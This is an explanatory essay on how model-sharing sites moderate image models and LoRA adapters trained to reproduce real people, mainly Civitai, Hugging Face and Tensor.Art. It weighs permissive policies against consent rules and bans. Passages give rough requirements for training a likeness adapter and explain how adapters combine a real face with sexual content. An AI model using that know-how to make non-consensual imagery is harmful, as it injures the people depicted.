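# How model-sharing sites moderate AI models made to reproduce real people

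## What a likeness model is and where such models are shared

A likeness model is an AI image model, or more often a small add-on file for one, trained to produce pictures of one particular real person. Much of the research literature calls these "deepfake models". Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, traced the first ones on Civitai, a website where users exchange image models, to November 2022, the month the site opened. Two years later Civitai carried about 34,000 of them, overwhelmingly of women. Likeness models can serve parody or fan art, but many people use them to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or generated, that are made or shared without that person's consent.

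The sites that host these files have adopted different policies. Civitai allowed them for two and a half years, with limits on what users could show publicly, and then banned them. Hugging Face, the largest general repository of AI models, has mostly waited for reports before acting. Much of the disagreement about which policy is right is about what kind of thing the file is and how much a site can see of its use.

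### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

A base model is a general image generator that produces a picture to match a user's typed description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, are the most relevant here. Both grew out of a technique called diffusion, in which developers add noise to a very large collection of captioned images and train the model to remove it. The trained model can then start from noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits the prompt. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. Both companies put weights online for download, so anyone with a good enough graphics card can change the model and run it at home, where the developer can't see how it is used.

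The usual way to change an image model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Someone can fine-tune a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock, or on photographs of a particular woman to get pictures of her. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a second complete model as large as the first. Users of image models call a complete model a checkpoint.

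Most makers of likeness models take a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft for language models. Their method leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For one layer of the model the arithmetic is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the layer's original grid of weights, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the grid that the adapted model uses. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and is added to it entry by entry. The person training the adapter picks the rank r, a small whole number. The constant α sets how strongly BA changes the weights, and dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes.

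Training on the chosen photographs adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. At the start, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base. *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant that starts from the same construction, calls A the "reduction" matrix and B the "reconstruction" matrix. The names fit because A reduces the layer's k inputs to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers to d.

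A layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights in its matrix W. At rank 16, B and A have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 weights each, or 98,304 together, about 1% as many as W. At two bytes per weight, B and A take up roughly 0.2 megabytes, compared with 19 for W. A real adapter corrects many layers. If it corrected 300 of this size, it would take up about 59 megabytes, compared with about 5.7 gigabytes for the matrices it corrects.

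Hu and colleagues guessed that such a small correction could be enough because the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288, but they experimented only on text. The best evidence that small corrections also work for faces is probably that so many people use them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the models under Civitai's "Celebrity" tag also had the LoRA tag.

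Adapters are easy to store and copy because they are small. In the GPT-3 example of Hu and colleagues, a fully fine-tuned copy took 350 gigabytes and an adapter 35 megabytes, so a company could store a hundred adapted versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training also used less memory, 350 gigabytes instead of 1.2 terabytes, because the software no longer had to keep running records for the frozen weights. Microsoft wanted these savings so that it could offer many customised models cheaply. A thousand likeness adapters of the size worked out above would fit on an ordinary memory stick, and re-uploading one takes moments.

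Users can also adjust an adapter's strength and combine it with other adapters. For example, fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* is a collection of adapters for visual styles such as "airy porcelain blue". Each comes with a preview picture and a trigger, a phrase that the user puts in the prompt to call up the style, and the page recommends a strength between 1.0 and 1.25. Likeness adapters work in much the same way, but they reproduce a face instead of a style. Because the corrections add together, a user can take the face from one adapter and the clothing, pose or nudity from others, or from the base model. A likeness adapter trained only on ordinary portraits can therefore supply the face in a sexual image.

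An adapter works only with a base model whose layers have matching shapes, but even so, adapters are the most common format on Civitai. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 232,164 items on the site up to January 2025, of which 94% were adapters of various kinds and 4% were checkpoints.

### What it takes to make one

At the end of 2024, a person could train a likeness adapter with as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and about 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues gathered these figures from model descriptions, online tutorials, and guidance on Civitai, which suggested 20 to 30 images for a Flux adapter. The figures are better read as minimums than as averages, because the 15 minutes comes from a YouTube video advertising how quick the process is, and some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Most of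 the 24 gigabytes holds the frozen base model during training. Cards with that much memory are expensive, but people buy them for games.

Each training picture also needs a caption. Writing captions by hand is slow, and Wagner and Cetinic report that most makers use automatic tagging programs instead. Some of the caption text often stays in the finished file, where the two researchers were able to read it.

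A person who wants a fake picture of someone may no longer need to train a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined image-editing tools that alter a single photograph according to a written instruction. Training a likeness model takes 20 images and some patience, while these editors need only one image and no training. They are not likeness models, because their weights contain nothing about the person in the photograph. The same editor works on anybody, so there is no model of that person for a site to find and delete. A likeness model can still place the person in new scenes from a prompt alone, without a source photograph each time.

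### What a model-sharing hub does

A model-sharing hub stores model files, gives each one a page, and lets other people find and download them. The page usually has a description, search tags, and preview images of what the model produces. Hubs differ a good deal in their other features.

Civitai is a community site for image generation. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024, and had raised more than $5 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Users post pictures, like and comment on them, and follow links from a picture to the models used to make it, so the site looks more like a social network than a software archive. It rates pictures on a five-step scale from PG to XXX, using automatic classifiers and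 some manual review, and puts a person-of-interest flag on models that depict a real person. Wagner and Cetinic note that for a time it also ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models.

Civitai also has its own currency, Buzz, which users buy at 1,000 to the dollar and spend on generating images or tipping model makers. When Hawkins and colleagues counted, likeness models had collected almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth about $1,500, or four cents a model. Reputation seems a likelier motive than tips for most uploaders. *Text to image*, a page in Civitai's 2026 developer documentation, shows Buzz split into pools, including a paid green pool for safe-for-work generation and a paid yellow pool for mature content.

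Buzz mattered more in bounties, which Civitai introduced in 2023. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described the launch. A user posts a request for a model or an image, with a description and some example pictures, and offers a sum of Buzz as a reward. Others compete to fill the request, and whoever submits the best entry receives the Buzz. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found that 84% had ended in an award. Bounties thus let people who had no graphics card and didn't want to work through tutorials have a model made to order.

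Tensor.Art, a site for making images and sharing the models that make them, is the nearest equivalent to Civitai. Ghosh and colleagues found no system there comparable to Civitai's paid user requests, but Tensor.Art did run contests to attract uploaders. 404 Media's *Dragon Ball Z Themed Competition Asks Users to Generate Images* covered an early contest whose three winners were all popular creators on Civitai, so at least some people were supplying both sites.

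Unlike Civitai, Hugging Face is a general repository. Researchers, universities and companies use it to share all kinds of models, including language models, as well as training data. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that it held over 2.9 million models and nearly a million datasets in July 2026. Preview images are optional, and the site has no equivalent of Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, so Hawkins and colleagues had to search by the names of base models and read the results by hand. They found far fewer likeness models there than on Civitai at the end of 2024. Image adapters are Civitai's main business but only a small part of Hugging Face's much broader collection, so Hugging Face's staff have less reason to look at them.

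### Hosting a file and running it

A hub that only hosts a model file can see who uploaded it and how often people download it. The downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the prompts and pictures don't pass through the hub. Civitai had rules about explicit images of real people, but Wagner and Cetinic point out that the site had no control over a model once someone had downloaded it.

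Many hubs also offer on-site generation, running models on servers they control so that visitors don't need a graphics card. This gives the operator much more control over how models are used, because every prompt and picture passes through its servers. The operator can refuse the prompt, check the picture or close the account. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that Civitai began blocking generator prompts that combined the names of real celebrities with sexual terms. The block did not affect people who ran downloaded copies of the same models outside the site.

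A hub sometimes relies on another company to run the models, and a filter imposed by that company may disappear when the hub changes suppliers. Civitai's generator at that time depended on an outside computing partner, OctoML, and users complained when a filter on sexual content appeared. Civitai soon told them in an update that it had found "a new potential inference partner" and that such images might return within a day.

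Responsibility for safeguards is harder to assign on Hugging Face. Its Spaces, which numbered 1.5 million in July 2026, are small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. Hugging Face provides the platform, but the user who builds a Space writes its code and decides whether to include any checks. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of the most-liked Spaces that produce images or video. They found checks on outputs in 3% of them and no checks on prompts or input images, though this method would miss any safeguard outside the Space's own code. Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to ask what the technical limits were, and which safeguards were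 the responsibility of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service. One such outside service, fal, keeps its style adapters on Hugging Face and directs users to run them through its own service.

### Removing an image and removing a model

Wagner and Cetinic describe what a hub shares as "not an end product but a tool for generating limitless derivative content". If a site deletes a sexual image of a woman, anyone who has the model can make another within seconds. Deleting the model from a hub stops new visitors from getting it there, but copies on other people's computers still work, and pictures already in circulation remain there.

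A policy can be stricter about images of real people than about the models that make them, or the reverse. Until 2025, Civitai's rules on real people dealt mainly with images. Hawkins and colleagues found that a likeness model could stay up as long as the images advertising it were not explicit, even if its tags or description hinted at sexual use. A site that also runs models can stop generating images with a particular model and still offer it for download.

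### Dates

- November 2022: Civitai launches.
- 2023: Civitai introduces bounties.
- May 2025: Civitai bans models of real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported.
- July 2025: Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricts celebrity and pornographic models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.
- July 2025: Hugging Face comes under scrutiny in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.
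- July 2026: AI Forensics and WIRED report on Hugging Face's Spaces, and Senator Hassan writes to the company.

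## The case for allowing the models and restricting their use

Until May 2025, Civitai let users share a model of almost any real adult and restricted the pictures made with it. The reasoning was that people have ordinary, lawful reasons to make such models, and that the harm comes from particular pictures, especially sexual ones made without the person's consent. On this view, a site should ban those pictures wherever it can see them, leave the model up for other uses, and remove it if the person depicted objects.

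Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, defended the site in a December 2023 VentureBeat interview with the journalist Sharon Goldman, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. Maier had become interested in the technology partly through likeness models. In 2022 he saw that people had "figured out how to put themselves into a model", and he made one for each member of his family.

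Supporters can point to other uses too. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of how model-sharing hubs make their rules, quotes a Civitai user who was annoyed that pictures of celebrities were disappearing: "There is something called fan art." The same study mentions political satire as a use of face-swapping software. Civitai's policy also allowed depictions of people who had agreed to be depicted, and these people could include adult performers.

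Some of these uses don't need a public hub. Someone who wants pictures of himself can train an adapter and keep it on his own computer, and a family can do the same. Fan art and satire are better reasons for a public page, because the people making the pictures are strangers to the person depicted and may not know how to train a model. However, they usually haven't asked that person for permission.

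Maier's main argument was about pornography in general. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman describes asking him why he had not simply banned explicit content and deepfakes. He replied with the New Testament parable in which pulling up the weeds would uproot the wheat as well. He also argued on technical grounds that hobbyists who trained models to draw naked bodies had improved faces and hands too, while Stability AI had removed nudity from its training data and ended up with a model that "could not render good looking people".

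That is a reasonable argument for tolerating pornographic models, but it applies poorly to likeness models. An adapter trained on 20 photographs of one woman mostly lets the base model reproduce her face. If Civitai deleted it, a user who wants better hands would probably lose nothing.

Maier also told Goldman that the "bad actors" were a small portion of users. The company said less than 20% of posted content was PG-13 or above, while 404 Media had published a figure of 60%, based on a set of 50,000 images. Both figures cover only images on Civitai's own service, not those people made at home with downloaded models.

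### Civitai's rules on real people

Civitai started with almost no rules. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, its staff told users that they had copied the terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". A fuller policy followed in mid-2023. For real people, the rules that Civitai adopted before the 2025 ban came to this:

- Users could not show a real person in "any mature or suggestive context". Civitai gave examples of unacceptable clothing, poses and body parts, and described the standard as "conservative high school dress code".
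- Users could use a real person's likeness only for non-commercial purposes.
- Civitai displayed a notice of these limits on pages that it had identified as involving a real person.
- The person depicted, or a legal representative, could ask Civitai for removal.

To enforce the first rule, Civitai ran every uploaded picture through Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service that flags mature content. If the software flagged a picture made with a model of a real person as suggestive, a human moderator had to review it before it appeared on the site. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to pictures that users generated on the site, apparently including those they never posted. It also had a three-strikes policy and paid users in Buzz for reporting violations.

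Maier said that half of his 15 employees worked on moderation, which is seven or eight people for a site whose users were generating 3 million images a day. Most of those images presumably didn't need human review, but the site clearly relied on automatic labels to find the ones that did. The labels in turn depended on uploaders. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* concluded that Civitai seemed to send pictures for manual approval only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person, which gave uploaders with bad intentions a reason not to mark it.

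The policy was also unclear about the models themselves. Civitai wrote that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and that it did not condone depictions without explicit consent. Read literally, this would have excluded most celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues found that many such models complied with the wording of the rules, and recommended that Civitai clarify the point. They quote an uploader who described a model of an adult performer as "trained by nsfw dataset" and said its results tended to be NSFW too.

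A more basic problem with removal on request was that the person had to discover the model first. When 404 Media contacted an Instagram influencer about a bounty for a model of her, she called it "beyond hurtful" and didn't know what she could do about it. Civitai took the bounty down after seeing her comments, and Maier said she had never contacted the company. He also said that people rarely asked for removals, which seems more likely to be because few knew about the models than because few minded. 404 Media found another bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online, who would have been even less likely to hear of it from a journalist.

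Maier said that Civitai was working on a way for people to "claim their likeness", but its record of handling complaints was mixed. When an artist objected to models that imitated the artist's style, Civitai staff replied by announcing a contest for the best imitation. That dispute was about style rather than likeness, but the reply probably discouraged other people from complaining.

In April 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a private storage feature that let users keep a model even after the site had deleted it. Unless Civitai made an exception for models of real people, users could still keep copies in Vault after the person depicted had successfully requested a model's removal.

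### The generator and OctoML

Civitai's approach should have worked best on its own image generator, where it could check what users were making. In 2023, OctoML ran the generator's models on Amazon's servers. On December 5, 2023, 404 Media reported, based partly on internal OctoML messages, that OctoML executives had said some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media also saw prompts from Civitai users for sexual images of real people.

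Civitai added two controls the same day, 404 Media reported in its follow-up. It blocked prompts that paired a celebrity's name with a sexual term, and it added an embedding it had designed to keep children out of sexual images. An embedding is a small file that changes what a model produces. Civitai already offered a similar one as an option for users who wanted tamer results. It applied the new one automatically whenever its software detected a mature theme in a prompt, and by that evening the new embedding's page showed more than 1.4 million images.

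The block on names had large gaps. When 404 Media tested it later that week, the generator blocked prompts for nude pictures of two famous singers but still produced sexual images of other celebrities. A Civitai representative had meanwhile told VentureBeat that such content "cannot be created or posted" on the platform. A filter of this kind can block only the names on its list, so a list of celebrities does not protect private people.

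OctoML's response went further. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, the company first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai and introduced its own measures, including a filter on every picture so strict that the prompt "woman nude" produced only an error message. Civitai encouraged its users to complain to OctoML and announced that it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday, four days after the investigation, OctoML had decided to end the relationship, citing its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI".

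OctoML's filter was cruder than Civitai's, and it blocked lawful adult content for people who had done nothing wrong. Its considerable advantage was that it only had to detect nudity, without identifying the person in the picture. Civitai wanted to allow both nudity and real people but not together, so its software had to recognise a real person every time, including people who weren't on any list.

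### Paid requests for real people

Bounties put more strain on the policy because Civitai now let users pay for a likeness model that did not yet exist. Maier said the idea dated from December 2022, when users were already contacting one another on Discord and Patreon to offer tips for models they wanted. Only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries. If that person later wanted to publish the winning model, Civitai required at least three sample images and put them through its usual review, but a model that stayed private needed no public samples.

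Ghosh and colleagues examined what people requested in their collection of 4,847 bounties, which ran to January 2025. They counted a bounty as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example images R, X or XXX, and 43% met that definition.

To find requests involving real people, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 the titles, descriptions and images of the non-explicit bounties. The model refused to process the most explicit images, so for the explicit bounties they gave it only the text. It flagged 346 requests. A human annotator checked them and confirmed 323, of which 299 were non-explicit and 24 explicit. Of the confirmed requests, 289 were about women and 31 were about men. Actors were the largest group, followed by influencers and adult performers.

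These numbers are probably too low because the annotator could remove requests that GPT-4.1 had flagged by mistake but did not search the rest for ones it had missed. This process would have missed an explicit bounty that identified its subject only through a picture. The researchers had one person do all the checking to limit exposure to disturbing material, so no second reader could catch errors. They had also chosen the language model based on that person's judgements.

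The study offers a small test of the self-portrait argument. In only four of the 323 requests did the requester claim that the pictures showed themselves or their spouse. One of the four said the pictures were of his wife only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no way for the supposed wife to confirm that she agreed. Some requesters may have wanted pictures of themselves without mentioning it, and other people would have trained a model at home, so four is not a good estimate of how common self-portraits are. It does suggest that most people who used bounties wanted something else.

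The researchers also checked how often Civitai displayed its notice about real people, which permitted only work-safe images and non-commercial use and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones (14 of 24). If those 24 were a random sample of a larger set, the 95% confidence interval would be about 39% to 76%, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

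The 14 pages with the notice may be more awkward for Civitai than the ten without it. Each page displayed the notice, which said that only work-safe images of the person were acceptable, alongside example images that Civitai itself had rated R or higher. Better recognition wouldn't have fixed this, because Civitai had evidently identified both the real person and the explicit material, and the pages were still up.

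The non-commercial condition also seemed inconsistent with the payment offered on the same page. Awards averaged $5.30 for non-explicit bounties of all kinds and $6.00 for explicit ones. Civitai may have meant the condition to cover only what people did with the finished model. Even so, it had created a paid market in likenesses of people who had no part in the transaction.

Civitai seems to have come to adopt a similar view. Between August 17 and 22, 2024, it banned bounties for real people but continued to allow the models. Users kept posting requests, and Ghosh and colleagues found both explicit and non-explicit ones still on the site when they wrote their paper.

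Suspending frequent offenders could have removed a good share of the requests for likenesses, and Civitai may not have needed better software to do it. The most active fifth of the people making these requests had posted about 56% of them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* had noted earlier that Civitai seemed reluctant to remove users, as opposed to their models or pictures.

### What happens after a download

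The main objection to the policy is that even if Civitai had enforced all of these rules perfectly, a user could still have downloaded a likeness model with a modest preview picture, combined it with a pornographic adapter, and made sexual images at home. A Civitai representative conceded to VentureBeat that this was possible.

Reporting suggests that people routinely used models of real people to make sexual images of them. In August 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described such images on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere, although they were "technically not allowed". In 2025, 404 Media described online groups whose members explained how easy it was to make these images of streamers and minor influencers, and linked to the Civitai models they had used. They ran the models on their own computers or rented ones, then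 posted the results to porn sites, Telegram and social media.

This kind of reporting can't show what share of downloads ended in sexual images, because a reporter who joins groups devoted to non-consensual pornography will meet the people who make it. But it is well established that people can easily use downloaded models to make such images, which is enough to refute any claim that Civitai's rules prevented misuse of the models.

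Stricter rules on the site may have encouraged downloading. The user who complained about fan art had just spent an hour saving celebrity models in case Civitai took them down, and planned to save more. The user may have had innocent reasons, but pictures made with those copies would bypass Civitai's checks.

The best reply is that a host can be held responsible only for what it runs and shows. A fan and an abuser may use the same file. The person who makes a sexual image chooses to do so, often in breach of the host's rules, and should bear the responsibility. If hosts had to remove everything that someone could misuse elsewhere, they would have to remove a lot of useful software.

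GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, has followed much the same principle. It hosts Metasploit, a collection of tools for breaking into computer systems, which security professionals use to test their own defences. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts how GitHub angered security researchers in 2021 by removing code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. GitHub then drafted a policy against tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it settled on a narrower one, focused on attackers using GitHub's own servers to deliver malicious software. GitHub also continued to host a popular face-swapping program, whose developers asked people not to use it for "inappropriate content".

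GitHub was less tolerant of DeepNude, a program that altered photographs of clothed women to make them look naked. GitHub quickly removed copies in 2019, although others were still on the site four years later. It seems to have been stricter with DeepNude because the program had only one plausible use, unlike the face-swapping program, which had many.

A likeness model falls somewhere between DeepNude and a face-swapping program. It has more innocent uses than DeepNude, but the reply is weaker for it than for a face-swapping program. The uploader of a likeness model knows whose face is in it and can ask that person's permission, while nobody could ask everyone whose face might end up in a general tool.

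Hosts can also learn something about a file without tracking how people use it after they download it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* distinguishes a model's intended use from its actual and possible uses. It is hard to monitor actual use or predict possible uses, but a moderator can often judge intended use from the title and description. A person's name in the title, together with a tag such as "porn", is reasonably strong evidence of what the model is intended for.

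Civitai did judge the model files themselves when the subject was children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic minors, and took this as a sign that proactive enforcement can work. Civitai therefore acted as though a host is responsible for models as well as pictures. A defender could fairly reply that models for making abuse material have no lawful use, while likeness models have several. But the case for allowing likeness models then depends on how valuable those uses are and whether they need a file that anyone can download.

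A host that wanted to be responsible only for what it ran could have let people use likeness models on its own servers without letting them download the files. Events in December 2023 showed how much the controls on such a service could miss, but Civitai would at least have been able to see the prompts and improve the controls. By also offering the files for download, Civitai gave users an easy way around all its rules about images. It still defended "the value of likeness content" in May 2025, when it announced that it was removing the models.

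## The case for removing models of people who have not consented

A host can't see what people do with a likeness model after they download it, but it can decide whether to offer the model at all. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could make uploaders state whether the person depicted agreed, and "require evidence of consent prior to hosting". Wagner and Cetinic don't propose a particular check, but they explain more fully why consent matters and want site policies that promote it. Neither paper lists its premises. Together they support an argument like this:

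1. People make a likeness model in order to reproduce one particular person.
2. That person has a claim over being reproduced in this way.
3. Once a host has given out the file, neither the host nor the person depicted can control what others make with it.
4. So the host should have the person's consent before it gives out the file.

The claim about purpose is the least controversial. The only reason to download a likeness adapter is to reproduce its subject. A base model can often draw a famous actor too, but only because he appeared somewhere in its very large collection of training pictures.

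The kind of claim the person has is less clear. Wagner and Cetinic call manipulating someone's likeness a severe violation of dignity that undermines autonomy, consent and "the right to self-ownership". They are writing about very realistic deepfakes, and they note that the consequences of pornographic ones range from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder. But a right to self-ownership seems too broad, because it would also cover the photographs and cartoons of politicians that newspapers print without permission, and few people think newspapers should have to ask.

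It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a person can object to strangers making sexual pictures of her. Civitai accepted this even under its old rules. That claim may be enough to justify removing the models, because the same portrait adapter can produce fan art or pornography, and the host cannot control which one a downloader makes.

The possibility that someone could misuse a model does not by itself show that the host needs permission from the person it reproduces. Supporters of consent can answer that the risk falls on one identifiable person, who usually gains nothing from the file. I think that is a good answer for private people but a less convincing one for a head of state.

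A consent rule also keeps a model off the site until the person depicted agrees, whereas Civitai's earlier policy kept the model up until that person complained. Wagner and Cetinic describe two services for victims, but neither replaces a consent rule, because both deal with existing images and not the models that make them. StopNCII lets people turn intimate images of themselves into short codes that partner sites use to block copies. Am I in Porn, run by the NGO digital dignity, helps people find and remove such material.

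Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 200 likeness models on Hugging Face and found no reference to consent in any of the descriptions they examined there. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented. Some uploaders may have had permission without mentioning it, but probably not many. A consent rule has little effect if nobody checks for consent before a model is published.

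### Civitai's ban of May 2025

Civitai went further than a consent rule. In an announcement dated 22 May 2025, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the company said it was removing models and images of real people altogether. The rule was as follows:

- It covered public figures, celebrities, influencers and private individuals alike.
- It applied at every content rating, including PG and PG-13, and regardless of context.
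- It included fan art of a character played by a celebrity. Civitai's example was Indiana Jones, whom Harrison Ford played.
- Uploaders kept access to their models and images for "a short period of time" before Civitai removed them.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai had already stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made it harder to find. Five days after the May announcement, the journalist Emanuel Maiberg searched the site and found that the models were gone (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 2025).

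Civitai attributed its ban on likeness models to payment companies and new laws, not to the argument from consent. Wagner and Cetinic noted that it presented the decision mainly as compliance. But Civitai also said it was working with partners on "consent-verification standards", which might let it bring back some likeness models.

Tensor.Art's restriction two months later was narrower. 404 Media described it as covering "real-world celebrities". If the site applied it that way, it gave private people less protection than film stars, even though film stars can more easily afford lawyers.

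Civitai later turned Civitai Green, a filtered view of its main site, into a standalone safe-for-work site with its own Buzz currency. In April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and mature content moved to civitai.red.

The ban probably still applies on both sites, although the evidence is indirect. The sites have separate terms of service. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Civitai's weekly announcements, lists changes to civitai.red's terms in September and to both sets in October, none of which concerns real people. The notes are detailed enough to include civitai.red's narrowing of its prohibition on flatulence to sexual content, so they would probably also have included a decision to allow models of celebrities again. They don't rule out a change when the sites split in April.

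How the sites work also suggests a single rule for both. Since November 2026, a creator has been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, but both sites share the same files. The sites divide material by how explicit it is, while the 2025 ban applied at every rating. The release notes from September to November don't mention a system for verifying consent.

They do describe a new service that lets users hire a creator to make something like a LoRA adapter, with Civitai holding the payment until the customer accepts the work. Bounties had attracted hundreds of requests for models of real people, so users will very likely try to commission them through this service too.

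### Hard cases

Instead of a total ban or a consent rule, a host could adopt a sexual-use rule, under which it removes a likeness model only if there are signs that its maker intended it for sexual images of someone who hasn't agreed to them. GitHub judges software in a similar way. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, staff consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give.

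The three rules lead to quite different results:

| Model | Total ban | Consent rule | Sexual-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film character with the actor's face | Remove | Keep if the actor agrees | Keep unless meant for sexual images |
| Head of state, for satire | Remove | Remove in practice, because few would agree | Keep |
| Dead person | Remove | Ask the estate, if there is one | Keep unless meant for sexual images |
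| Face blended from several people | Remove if anyone is recognisable | Keep if everyone recognisable agrees | Keep unless sexual and someone is recognisable |
| The uploader's own face | Remove | Keep after an identity check | Keep, but check identity if sexual |
| Someone the uploader calls a spouse | Remove | Keep if the spouse confirms it | Keep, but ask the spouse if sexual |

The title of a film-character model doesn't reliably show whether it reproduces the actor. A cartoon version of an adventurer in a hat may look nothing like the actor, while a photographic one is a likeness model of the actor whatever the uploader calls it. Hawkins and colleagues took this view when labelling models, and counted those that named only the character an actor had played. An actor's consent to appear in a film doesn't cover new scenes generated by strangers.

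A consent rule is hardest to defend in the case of satire, because it lets politicians block models used to mock them. A host could exempt models of heads of state, but it couldn't limit the exemption to satire, because the same file could also produce sexual images and fake news photographs. A rule against only sexual uses would allow satire, but it would also allow the fake news photographs.

3DExport, a marketplace for 3D files, has a workable approach to models of dead people. Its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* requires authorisation from the estate or rights holder where the law calls for it. This makes sense for an actor who died recently, whose family may be distressed by what people make, but less sense for a historical figure like Napoleon. Civitai's announcement said it would remove anything "based on a real human being", which, read literally,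 covers historical figures too.

Blended faces need a more technical answer. A user who loads two likeness adapters at once gives the model the weights

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths that the user chooses for the two people. Setting s₂ to zero brings back the first person alone. A host that offers both adapters so that people can blend them therefore also offers each person separately. If the maker publishes only the combined correction, users can't easily take it apart, and the host can look at what comes out. If nobody in the pictures is recognisable, it is hard to see whose consent the host would need.

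A file trained on several people, with a separate trigger for each, is better thought of as several likeness models, and a host that requires consent should ask for each person's consent. One of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues examined was called "Famous People".

A total ban looks least reasonable when people upload models of themselves. A rule against sexual use would allow the non-sexual ones, but an adult performer might want to publish a sexual model of herself. The host would then have to check that the uploader is the performer, so even this rule requires a way to verify consent.

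A good test of a consent rule is how it handles a user who says the model depicts his wife. Civitai's bounties gave the supposed wife no way to confirm that she agreed. A host with a consent rule should hear from her directly, through contact details it has some reason to believe are hers. She should also be able to refuse without her husband finding out. The host could, for instance, send him the same vague message it sends for every unsuccessful upload. Even with these safeguards, she may have agreed under pressure.

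### How a host could verify consent

The easiest method is to have uploaders tick a box declaring that the person consented. Civitai already uses a similar declaration for another purpose. Since October 2026, creators who train on the MiniMax H3 model have had to confirm that they had the right to train and share the result before publishing it. A declaration won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but it takes almost no effort and gives the host a clear reason to suspend anyone who lied.

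A host could ask for a signed document. 3DExport requires "clear, written, legally valid authorization" that explicitly permits commercial distribution, and it can demand proof. Because it doesn't routinely ask for that proof, it doesn't have to store a document for every file, but forged permission may go unnoticed until someone complains. 3DExport also bans sexual deepfakes outright.

A document offered as proof of consent has to cover the making of a likeness model. Photographers commonly have their subjects sign a model release, which allows the use of pictures from a session. According to *Legal Recommendations*, guidance from the image company Magnific, no standard release covers new AI depictions that the session didn't capture. Magnific also prohibits output that could damage an identifiable person's reputation or honour, whatever the release allows. A release for a likeness model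 would need to let the person agree separately to training, downloads by strangers, commercial use and sexual use.

The strongest practical check would involve the person depicted. It might work like this:

1. The uploader names the person and submits the model, which stays private.
2. The host contacts the person, or an agent in the case of a celebrity, and explains what a downloadable model can do.
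3. The person proves their identity with a document and a short live video.
4. A reviewer compares the video with the training photographs and a few modest sample pictures from the model.
5. The person chooses which uses to permit, and the host records the decision against that exact file.

Step 5 matters because an uploader could otherwise get approval for one file and then replace it with another.

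Checking likeness models would take a lot of work if uploads continued at their old rate. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 new ones on Civitai in December 2024. At ten minutes of staff time each, checking that many would take about 400 hours a month, or two and a half full-time jobs. 404 Media reported that the site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. Checking all of those would have taken more than 8,300 hours.

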